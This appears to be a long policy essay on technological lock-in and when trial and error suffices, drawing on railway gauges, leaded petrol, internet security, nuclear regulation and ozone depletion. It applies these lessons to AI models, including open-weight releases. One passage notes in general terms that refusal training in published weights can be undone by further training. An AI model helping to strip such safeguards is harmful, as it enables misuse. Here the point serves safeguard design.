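The need for compatibility can outlast the equipment that created it. More than half of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the track or rolling stock from his time is still in use, and engineers have mostly thought a broader gauge would be better. The width has lasted because rails and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is still there. A new line also has to fit its neighbours. Spain, which has a different gauge from France, has put up with the break at the border because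 conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

Safeguards can run into the same difficulty. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that lead in petrol disabled catalytic converters. Refineries and filling stations therefore had to supply unleaded fuel before the new cars could use their converters.

Many technologies also become more attractive as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from experience, suppliers appear, and users benefit from having what everyone else has. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The standard model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, people arrive in random order, choose whichever of two techniques, A and B, is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. At the start, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half have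 the opposite preferences. Each technique gains 0.1 in value for every person who has already adopted it.

At first, everyone follows their own taste, and market shares drift at random. Once A is 21 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. A market that starts with no adopters settles on A or B after 441 adopters on average. The table shows how much a lucky start matters and what it would take to reverse the outcome.

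| A's lead over B | Chance that A takes the whole market | Bonus needed before someone who prefers A will choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | more than 2.0 |
| 7 | 67% | more than 2.7 |
| 14 | 83% | more than 3.4 |
| 21 | 100% | more than 4.1 |
| 121 | 100% | more than 14.1 |

If B is the safer technique, a small subsidy at the start could well be enough to establish it. The same subsidy does nothing if it comes a hundred adopters after the market has tipped. The random order of arrival stands for whatever an observer can't predict, which in real cases is often a decision somebody made for unrelated reasons. For example, most nuclear power stations cool their reactors with ordinary water, a design that Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes as inferior to others. He traces its dominance largely to the US Navy, which developed it heavily for submarines, so it had a long head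 start when a civilian market appeared.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers soon settle on one side, and after that no modest payment will persuade a single driver to switch. A switch is still possible if everyone makes it together. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on one day in September 1967, but this took a law, years of preparation and a government able to make everyone move at once. No government has that power over a technology in use across many countries.

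Habits and skills are also a kind of capital. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout was partly meant to stop an early typewriter from jamming. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became the standard because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had. Unlike a dam, this kind of capital doesn't wear out, because each new generation has a reason to learn the same skill.

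People who earn money from a technology can also make safeguards harder to add. Parson notes that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly. The beneficiaries can therefore organise years before the victims know they have been harmed. When General Motors first tried lead as a petrol additive in 1921, other additives that stopped engines from knocking were already known, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, but the company's researchers expected lead to make more money. Thomas Midgley, who invented the lead additive, insisted that it was no danger to public health. Fuel companies later fought hard to keep it. The chemistry writer Mike Sutton estimates that it was in use for about a hundred years and that people campaigned against it for almost as long.

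Entrenchment can also distort the evidence about a technology's risks, as happened with the lead industry. For decades one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment, and regulators based a mistaken safety limit on his findings. Collingridge thought bias was harder to discover when a few experts dominated a field, or when experts on different sides received unequal funding. If he was right, waiting for more knowledge before adding safeguards may not produce reliable knowledge.

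The historian Thomas Hughes said that when these mechanisms combine, a large technical system acquires "technological momentum", because its machines, trained staff, companies and regulators all keep it going in the same direction. One of his cases was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the war it had expensive plant and experienced engineers with too little to do, so it applied the same methods to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol couldn't compete with cheap imported oil, but in December 1933 the new Nazi government signed a contract with IG Farben, the company BASF had merged into, guaranteeing the petrol's price and sales. Hughes thought momentum could be overcome. He thought American carmakers had changed course after the oil embargo of 1973 because fuel prices, foreign competition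 and regulation all pressed on them together.

### Do markets get stuck with worse technologies?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) doubt that entrenchment often leaves people with a worse technology than they could have had. They accept that early choices persist, but not that persistence shows a mistake. An old machine may be worth keeping because a new one costs more than it saves. A choice may also look bad only in hindsight, because nobody could have known better at the time. In their view, persistence is harmful only when people know of a better option that is worth the cost of switching and still don't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this should be rare, because anyone who notices it can usually make money by fixing it.

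Another of Arthur's examples shows how that would work. Technique A gives the first ten adopters a payoff of 10 each, the next ten 11, and so on. Technique B gives the first ten only 4 each, but its payoff rises by 3 with every further ten adopters. People who look only at today's payoff all choose A, and a hundred of them receive 1,450 altogether, compared with the 1,750 they would have received from B. If a company owned B, it could match A's offer by paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, at a total cost of 90. From the thirty-first adopter onwards B would be the better deal, so the company could raise its price and earn the 90 back several times over.

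The evidence for the best-known examples of harmful lock-in has also turned out to be weak. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at between 2% and 6%. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics whom Puffert consulted, estimates about 10%. It isn't obvious that either gain would cover the cost of retraining the world's typists. Video recorders are an even weaker example. Sony's Betamax and VHS were technically very similar, although many people remember Betamax as a better system that lost by bad luck. VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer, which suited American buyers who wanted to tape a whole football game.

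Britain's coal wagons are better evidence that lock-in can do harm. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways moved coal in small, antiquated wagons, which the economist Thorstein Veblen called "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. The historian Peter Scott has estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the government had nationalised both the mines and the railways. Another historian has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found few customers who benefited from that. The rules were part of what had become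 entrenched, and rules written as safeguards can become entrenched too.

Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that there are few proven cases of lock-in to an inferior technology, at least where buyers bear the consequences of their own choice. But safeguards are mostly for situations where other people bear them. The owner of a better keyboard can charge typists for it because the typists gain. In Los Angeles in the 1950s, most of the benefit of a cleaner car would have gone to people other than its driver, so a company that subsidised clean cars could not have earned the money back from its customers. Companies therefore lacked the profit motive that protects buyers in Arthur's example.

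The case for early safeguards holds even if nobody has made a mistake. The owner of the dirty power station is behaving sensibly, but the government still has to impose a charge that it could have avoided by acting sooner. The sceptics' point about hindsight is harder to answer, because nobody in 1830 could have known which railway gauge would suit the trains of 1930, and a government that had imposed one early might well have picked a worse one. Entrenchment strengthens the case for a particular early safeguard only if people have some idea of what they are guarding against.

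### Early security choices on the internet

Some people warned about computer security early in the internet's history. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, uses this history as a lesson for AI. Engineers working for the US Department of Defense designed the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976, an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* had documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that the complexity of most operating systems made security very hard to achieve.

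In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control, and Morris could not stop it. Within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but policymakers left the network's structure alone, and the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. Then the network became commercial. A 2002 study sponsored partly by the Defense Department's research agency listed users, internet providers, governments and copyright owners among the groups with a stake in how it worked. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws had in effect become locked in.

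This is a good example of a known risk that wasn't fixed when it would have been easy to fix. The cost of the delay is less clear. The report puts the damage at "millions of dollars annually" and then cites an estimate of consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States. We also don't know how much of the loss a more secure design would have prevented, or whether a stricter network would have spread as widely. The report acknowledges that the early choices made the internet's benefits possible.

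Most web traffic is now encrypted, although the original protocols sent everything in the open. Engineers added encryption as a new layer on top of the old protocols, so a website could adopt it without waiting for every other machine to change. Late safeguards are much easier to add when they can work this way. A fix to the underlying protocols is harder because, like a new railway gauge, it only helps once most networks have adopted it.

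### AI models that can and can't be withdrawn

Bommasani and colleagues point out that advanced AI differs from the internet in ways that should make safeguards easier to add. Developers can test a system in isolation and have more control over how people use it. This is true of a model that runs only on its developer's own computers. The developer can retrain the model, filter requests and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse it, or switch it off.

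Safeguards are hard to add to an open-weight model after release because the developer has published its numerical parameters, or weights, for anyone to copy, run and modify. Someone who downloads the weights has no account for the developer to close, and can run the model without any filters. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can undo much of this with a modest amount of further training. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer can't recall the existing copies, any more than a government can recall a published weapon design. Popular websites might agree to take the files down, which would make the model harder for casual users to find, though probably not for someone determined to misuse it.

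The chance to add safeguards to an AI model ends the day its weights are published, even if the model never becomes popular, because a single copy is enough for misuse. With cars, correction became harder over decades, and a government that acted ten years late still achieved something. Publishing weights does have real benefits, since outside researchers can examine the model and businesses that use it need not worry that its developer will withdraw it. But the developer cannot withdraw it from criminals either.

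Developers therefore have to build safeguards into such a model's weights before publishing them, and make those safeguards hard to remove. One possible safeguard is to filter the training data. If a developer removes material on how to carry out cyberattacks, for example, the model has less of that knowledge to reveal when someone removes its refusals. An attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more effort and expertise than removing refusals.

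The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the weights on November 4, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that removing cyberattack material had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering took away only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Filtering may work better for dangerous knowledge that is narrower and has less to do with what customers want. The scores also don't measure how easily someone could restore the lost ability, which matters more for an open-weight model than the size of the initial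 drop.

For models that run only on a company's own computers, the obstacle is resistance from users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model's style and others because they were emotionally attached to it and felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did so on February 13 and did not reverse the decision when users protested again.

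A company can withdraw a popular model, but in the case of GPT-4o, this seemingly harmless product change took six months longer than planned. Switching was easy, since users had no equipment to replace and the successor was in the same app, but habit and attachment were enough to reverse the first attempt. Users might have accepted the removal more readily if OpenAI had told them the model was dangerous. The case is also weak evidence about withdrawing a whole generation of models, when people would have no similar product to move to.

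### How deep is the dependence on AI?

Businesses are in much the same position. A firm that uses AI to draft letters or summarise documents can usually replace one company's model with another's in days or weeks, so a regulator could order the withdrawal of a single faulty model without much disruption. But how hard it would be for the firm to do without AI altogether depends on what it has given up since adopting it.

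Most American firms still don't depend much on AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. These figures measure use rather than dependence, which is harder to measure, but someone who consults a chatbot a few times a year can still do the job without it, because the old procedures exist and the staff remember them.

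Software is the main exception. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to it. If AI agents write and maintain a program for several years, the company may have code that none of its employees has read, and fewer employees who could take it over. The decay of skills described in *The enrichment paradox* could then make withdrawing from AI impractical rather than just costly, even for a firm that never deliberately chose to depend on it.

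The suppliers are already more committed than most of their customers. In a securities filing, the AI company Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…*, Fortune, November 2026). Some of that money is not yet spent, and data centres can run newer and safer models as easily as old ones, so the investment doesn't entrench any particular model. But it gives the company and its creditors a strong reason to oppose any rule that would leave the data centres idle. A rule that requires changes to the models but lets the data centres keep running should meet less resistance.

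## When does trial and error work, and when does it fail?

Entrenchment makes errors harder to correct, but most technologies became safer because people made errors and then corrected them. Anyone who wants early safeguards has to explain why trial and error would not be good enough.

The philosopher Karl Popper defended trial and error as a way to run a whole society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism prompted him to write the two books that set out this view. He argued that attempts to rebuild society to a single plan fail because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict what people will learn. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", which the encyclopedia entry *Piecemeal Social Engineering* describes as small, incremental reform that people keep amending in the light of experience. A small reform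 that goes wrong does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. A government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result, and if it is powerful enough to silence complaints, it may never hear about its failures.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technology. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* attacking the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that anyone who has to know beforehand how things will turn out can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because engineers have watched the early ones fail. A society that stops after the first generation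 has therefore faced the danger of the early models without using what engineers learned from them.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a general theory of two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing a harm before it occurs. Resilience is the capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by Short (1990), explains Wildavsky's reasons, which were that nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance and that the same object often brings both safety and harm. He therefore wanted regulators to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than insist that it do no harm. According to Contemporary Thinkers, an online guide to political writers, he also warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical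 with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

Caution also takes money that could make people safer in other ways. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) cite estimates that highway safety programmes cost $140,000 for each life they saved, while one proposed safety device for nuclear reactors would have cost $3 billion per life. At $140,000 per life, $3 billion would save more than 21,000 people, though the cost of saving each additional life would surely rise long before all the money was spent.

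Wildavsky added that risk-taking makes societies rich and that rich societies are safer. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, agrees that this holds on average but doubts that a little more wealth always helps, since people in Utah live much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short objects that scientists discovered many hazards through careful study and monitoring, often with government support, so the progress didn't come only from ordinary commercial use. He also thinks Wildavsky pays too little attention to fairness, because the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who took the risk. Still, Wildavsky is surely right that some vital knowledge comes only from trials and use, and Short accepts this.

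### Five conditions

The trials that Popper and Wildavsky had in mind mostly shared certain features. Morone and Woodhouse, two political scientists who studied how the United States regulates risky technologies, name two of them: the effects of errors must be bearably mild, and people must get intelligible feedback fairly promptly. It helps to separate prompt feedback from intelligible feedback, and to add one condition about speed and another about scale. Trial and error then works well when:

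1. people survive their errors and can try again;
2. they notice the harm soon;
3. they can trace the harm to its cause;
4. they can correct the error faster than the harm grows;
5. small trials resemble full-scale use.

All of these are matters of degree. Feedback on pesticides often took decades, which slowed learning but did not prevent it, and Morone and Woodhouse were surprised by how well trial and error had worked.

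### Errors that nobody can learn from

Suppose a society runs a 1% risk of ruin every year, where ruin means a loss so great that it cannot try again. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Ten technologies that each carry a yearly risk of 0.1% give about the same result, even though each might look acceptable alone. Experience is also a poor warning, because a society running a 1% risk has a 74% chance of getting through its first thirty years without ruin, and each of those years will seem to confirm that the critics were wrong.

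The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an ethical version of this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). He observed that evolution proceeds by small steps, none of which puts everything at risk, so it can continue despite countless mistakes. Modern technology proceeds by a few enormous steps and so loses this protection. Jonas allowed that people may gamble with what is theirs, but he held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, which he thought had an unconditional duty to continue. When the stakes are this high and forecasts conflict, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

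In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work for existential risks because nobody gets to learn from the error. He defined these as risks that threaten to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes clear that such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. If civilisation collapsed and never recovered, the survivors might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still have no way to try again.

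The philosopher Toby Ord agrees in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has to act before the first existential catastrophe. He puts the total risk of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, or about 0.18% a year. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving them. Ord's estimate is a personal judgement, and he thinks people can reduce the risk.

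People can still learn from smaller errors. A pandemic that kills millions teaches doctors and governments a good deal that would help against a worse one, and engineers learn from near-accidents. Bostrom's argument rules out learning from a fatal error, but it doesn't show that the fatal error will come without instructive smaller ones before it. An optimist about trial and error has to show that smaller errors will come first and be similar enough to the fatal one to teach the right lesson.

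### How plausible must a catastrophe be?

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors proposed a version of the precautionary principle for risks of ruin. They argued that if people keep taking such a risk, ruin eventually becomes practically certain, even if the probability each time is tiny, and no benefit along the way can make up for it. LSE's *Risky Business* explains that, under this principle, precaution should settle an issue only when the harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. Taleb and his co-authors therefore left nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because they considered the harm from a reactor accident local, but they opposed genetically modified crops, which they thought could do damage that spreads worldwide.

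Ruin is practically certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the yearly risk again starts at 1%, but people learn to halve it every ten years, the chance of surviving a century is 82%. The chance of surviving forever is hardly any lower, because the later risks add up to almost nothing. So the argument is a stronger case against a permanent gamble than against a dangerous period that people are working to end.

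A bigger difficulty is that people can imagine a way for almost any activity to end the world. Someone could misuse a rocket designed to push asteroids away from the Earth to push one towards it. If the rule applied to any probability of ruin above zero, it would forbid both building the rocket and leaving the Earth undefended. The rule needs a threshold of plausibility, or at least a comparison between the probability of ruin from acting and from not acting. Wildavsky noticed the same problem in 1979, when he wrote that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred.

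In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst who follows Wildavsky, would allow an outright ban only if a risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He thinks it would be unwise to ban all new AI technologies for fear of a *Terminator* scenario. But his requirement of high probability can't be right for the worst outcomes, since it would permit a technology with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. His later version of the test, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), leaves out probability but still requires the threat to be immediate, which would rule out banning a chemical that does its damage forty years after people use it.

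The threshold for taking precautions probably shouldn't be fixed. The worse a possible harm is, the less likely it should have to be to justify a precaution, and more burdensome precautions should require better evidence. An explanation of how the harm could happen that fits known science might be enough to justify a test or a cap on the number of users, but a worldwide ban would need much more evidence. Thierer himself finds licensing for aircraft and drugs easier to justify than a ban, because licensing delays innovation without ending it.

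### Harm that appears late or has no obvious cause

Suppose a million people a year start using a product, and one user in twenty falls ill twenty years later. By the time the first users fall ill, twenty million people have used the product. Even if the company withdraws it immediately, a million of them will become ill over the next twenty years. Testing the product on volunteers for five years would not have revealed the harm. Such delays are fairly common. Morone and Woodhouse write that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to build up, and that lead and asbestos took longer.

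When decision-makers can't wait for one result before trying the next option, they can sometimes try several at once. The Manhattan Project did this with methods of enriching uranium because its leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. If three options each take ten years to test, testing them together saves twenty years. With consumer products, however, this also exposes people to three possible harms at the same time, and the results still take ten years.

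Prompt feedback isn't much use if people can't tell what caused it. If a chemical causes 100 cases a year of a disease that otherwise strikes ten people, doctors will notice quickly. If it causes 100 extra cases of a disease that strikes 100,000, they probably won't, because chance alone typically moves that total by about 300 from year to year. Morone and Woodhouse describe this problem with the pesticide EDB, which caused cancer in animals at high doses. People who had absorbed low doses had also been exposed to so many other possible causes of cancer that researchers could hardly isolate EDB's effect. More than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use in the United States at the time, and scientists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them to see whether they caused cancer.

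The difficulty is even greater with social effects. If a police force puts more officers in the subway and crime falls, the cause could be the officers, the economy or the weather. Pilot programmes can help by letting researchers compare places with and without the change, but Morone and Woodhouse admit that the results are often ambiguous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks better when the causal mechanism was well identified, even if the technology was new.

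Courts also need to trace harm to its cause. Marchant and Stevens, in the *UC Davis Law Review*, call liability the best-known way of governing a technology after it has done harm. But a victim who can't show which product caused an illness has nobody to sue. Short observes that American injury law has not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that stay hidden for years. In such cases, a company may learn little from its errors because other people bear the consequences.

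### Harm that grows faster than the response

A harm that doubles every six months grows 64-fold during a three-year response. If people also take two years to notice it, it grows 1,024-fold over the five years. If a harm instead grows by the same amount every year and people notice it after ten years, it grows only 30% during a three-year response, which makes the problem worse but doesn't change its nature.

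Things that copy themselves, such as infections, invasive species and computer worms, typically grow by doubling. The doubling eventually stops, for example when a disease runs out of people to infect, but it may continue for longer than a legislature takes to pass a law. Partial measures have to be fairly strong. When a harm doubles every six months, a clean-up has to remove about 11% of it every month just to keep it from growing. Removing 8% a month slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

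Governments can partly control how quickly they respond. If officials can act in one year instead of three, the harm grows fourfold rather than 64-fold. A government might respond faster by deciding in advance who can order a withdrawal and what evidence they need, but entrenchment slows the response.

### What a clean record can prove

If *n* independent trials all succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure in each trial is no higher than about 3/*n*. If that chance is *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is less than 5% when *p* is higher than about 3/*n*. A hundred successes therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million successes.

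The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran into this problem in 1982, when it proposed a safety goal for reactors. Morone and Woodhouse calculate that for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal allowed an accident that killed one person no more than once in 10,000 years. Under the 3/*n* rule, confirming this would take 30,000 years of accident-free operation for one reactor, or 300 years for a hundred reactors. The goal allowed an accident that killed a hundred people no more than once in a million years per reactor, which would take a hundred reactors 30,000 years to confirm. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that experience could show whether reactors met the goal only if they were much more dangerous than it allowed.

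The rule also covers only trials like those already made. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, which suggests that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes carry an extinction risk below about 0.15% per century. Ord makes a similar calculation. This estimate does not cover engineered viruses, which nobody could make during almost all of that time. Even for asteroids, the figure may be too low. Bostrom warned in 2002 that this kind of evidence has a selection effect, because people can examine the record only on a planet where they have not gone extinct.

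Small trials can mislead for the same reason. Early nuclear engineers relied on a strong building around the reactor to hold in the radiation if the core melted. As reactors grew larger in the 1960s, regulators could no longer be sure the building would hold, so success with the small reactors was not evidence that the large ones were safe. Some projects can't be tried at a small scale at all. Kling's *On wicked problems and public policy* quotes a well-known planning paper that gives the example of a freeway. Nobody can build one just to see how it works and then easily correct it.

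Large systems also have many more ways to go wrong. Ten devices can interact in 45 pairs, but a thousand can interact in 499,500, about 11,000 times as many. Most of these pairs will be harmless, but a trial with ten devices tests very few of them. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses accidents in which rare combinations of events cause failures in systems that experts have tested and analysed well. Safety equipment adds more combinations. Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* raises the concern that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes creating new dangers.

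When people can't learn enough from trials, they have to rely on theory. Harremoës (2003), in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, contrasts trial and error, which depends on association, with design, which depends on knowing causes. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the chance of a meltdown by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to one. They then combine the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves, for which they have plenty of data.

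This method is useful but easy to get wrong. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, they fail together one time in a million. But if one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a flood, they fail together about eleven times as often. An analyst who overlooks the flood will underestimate the risk by that factor, and a century of operation without a joint failure might not reveal the mistake.

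### Limit the worst outcome, then learn

Morone and Woodhouse asked why civilian technology had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite many warnings and close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had done their job badly, but found them following parts of a sensible strategy, often without having spelled it out.

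Their strategy starts with cautious protections against the worst outcome. Regulators then reduce uncertainty by testing the most important risks and monitoring experience. As they learn more, they tighten the precautions if the danger looks worse than they feared and relax them if it looks milder. The regulation of genetic engineering came closest to the full strategy. In the 1970s, American research authorities banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the others, then gradually dropped most of the rules as tests and experience turned out well.

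Suppose again that a technology has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cause ruin, but that people first build containment that holds 99 times in 100. The yearly risk of ruin falls to 0.01%, and the chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to 99%. Accidents still happen about once a century, but people will almost certainly survive to study what went wrong and prevent the next one. Containment therefore allows trial and error to continue where it would otherwise be reckless. This is a more attractive case for early safeguards than the claim that dangerous technologies leave no room for learning.

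Morone and Woodhouse think that when the conditions for trial and error fail, regulators should try to restore them rather than give up on the method. They should limit damage where errors would be severe, control other influences where causes are unclear, and test alternatives side by side where results come late. The same approach applies to the two conditions about speed and scale. Capping the number of users slows the growth of harm, and running a series of trials, each several times larger than the last, gives people a chance to notice effects that appear only at larger scales.

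The strategy is weakest where people need it most. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that nobody can put a containment building around the atmosphere or run a realistic test of a warmer planet. Their strategy also requires someone to suspect the worst outcome in time, and nobody suspected that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer until those chemicals had been in use for years. The good American record is weaker evidence for the strategy than it seems, since a few decades without a catastrophe are consistent with a fairly high risk of one. Morone and Woodhouse mention luck as a possible explanation for the record and can't entirely rule it out.

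### What Wildavsky concedes

Wildavsky's position is closer to theirs than his slogans suggest, because his advice assumes that people should keep their errors small enough to recover from. In *Trial Without Error* he wanted society to guard against the most likely or the most dangerous evils and to rely on resilience for the rest. He also said that if nuclear power were about to dominate the energy supply, he would want to limit it, because a country with several sources of energy can cope with the failure of one. In his later book he recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses".

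Wildavsky had been more explicit a year before Three Mile Island. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) consider a society that believes the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They write that such a society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Wildavsky generally doubted that modern societies were so fragile, but he accepted that they would need this foresight if they were.

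*Searching for Safety* is less clear about when this exception applies. Short reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he recommended more resilience, since a badly informed precaution may do more harm than good. This test doesn't account for how bad the error would be, so following it would mean relying on resilience even when a danger is hard to predict and would leave nobody alive to recover.

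Baum (2015) makes this objection in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, using the example of an encounter with extraterrestrials or an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. People could do little to become resilient to either, so they would do better to make the encounter less likely. Baum also doubts that anticipation needs as much knowledge as Wildavsky required. During the Black Death, the Venetians didn't know that bacteria caused the plague, but they knew that something was spreading it, so they quarantined incoming ships.

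Wildavsky would have replied that for every quarantine, many other precautions based on equally thin knowledge achieve nothing or make matters worse. The warning is fair, especially for precautions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Venice's quarantine, by contrast, delayed some ships, and the city could have dropped it at any time if the theory behind it had proved wrong.

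## What does the history of technological risks show?

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson explains why societies have handled some risks much better than others by separating knowledge of a risk from control over it. Knowledge means understanding what the danger is, which activities cause it and how. Control means having the technical skill, legal authority and political support to do something about it. Under the control dilemma, societies lose control of a technology as they learn about it, but Parson finds that strong control can make up for poor knowledge. Venice, for example, could quarantine ships without understanding the plague because it controlled its harbour.

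He describes three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have managed badly.

| Record | Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Familiar harms from new technology | Good | Slow at first, then catches up | Known air pollutants |
| Better | Systems with precaution built in | Limited | Strong | Nuclear power, airliners |
| Better | Hazardous research | Very poor | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
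| Worse | Newly discovered kinds of harm | Late and disputed | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Ozone depletion, smog, acid rain |
| Worse | Harms that depend on how people respond | Poor until people use the technology | Weak, because users are scattered | Smartphones |
| Worse | Loosely defined technologies | Poor | Weak, because rules miss their target | Nanotechnology, AI |

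The types overlap, and Parson doesn't offer them as a complete classification.

Familiar harms are the easiest to manage. A new engine may work in a new way, but if it burns fuel, engineers can predict what will come out of the exhaust, and doctors may already know what that does to the lungs. As Parson puts it, even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". People who want controls often fail in their first attempts. But as the industry grows, its harm gets harder to dismiss, and as engineers improve the equipment, controls get cheaper. Parson thinks that cleaner methods have roughly kept pace with growing pollution, or slightly outpaced it.

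He adds the important condition that late rules count as a success only if nothing in nature collapses or changes permanently before they catch up. So the good record with familiar pollutants is evidence that societies can overcome entrenchment, but it provides little evidence about irreversible harm.

### Ozone: late discovery, fast correction, slow recovery

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything, so they passed every safety test people thought to apply. But because they are stable, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, after CFCs had been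 in use for more than forty years.

Parson finds that nearly all the most difficult environmental disputes of the past half-century began with the discovery of a new kind of harm. Scientists have honest doubts about the harm, and companies that sell the product responsible have a reason to encourage those doubts. Regulators may also lack a law that covers it. He excludes climate change because scientists had understood its basic mechanism for more than a century, and he blames most of the later controversy on interests opposed to controls.

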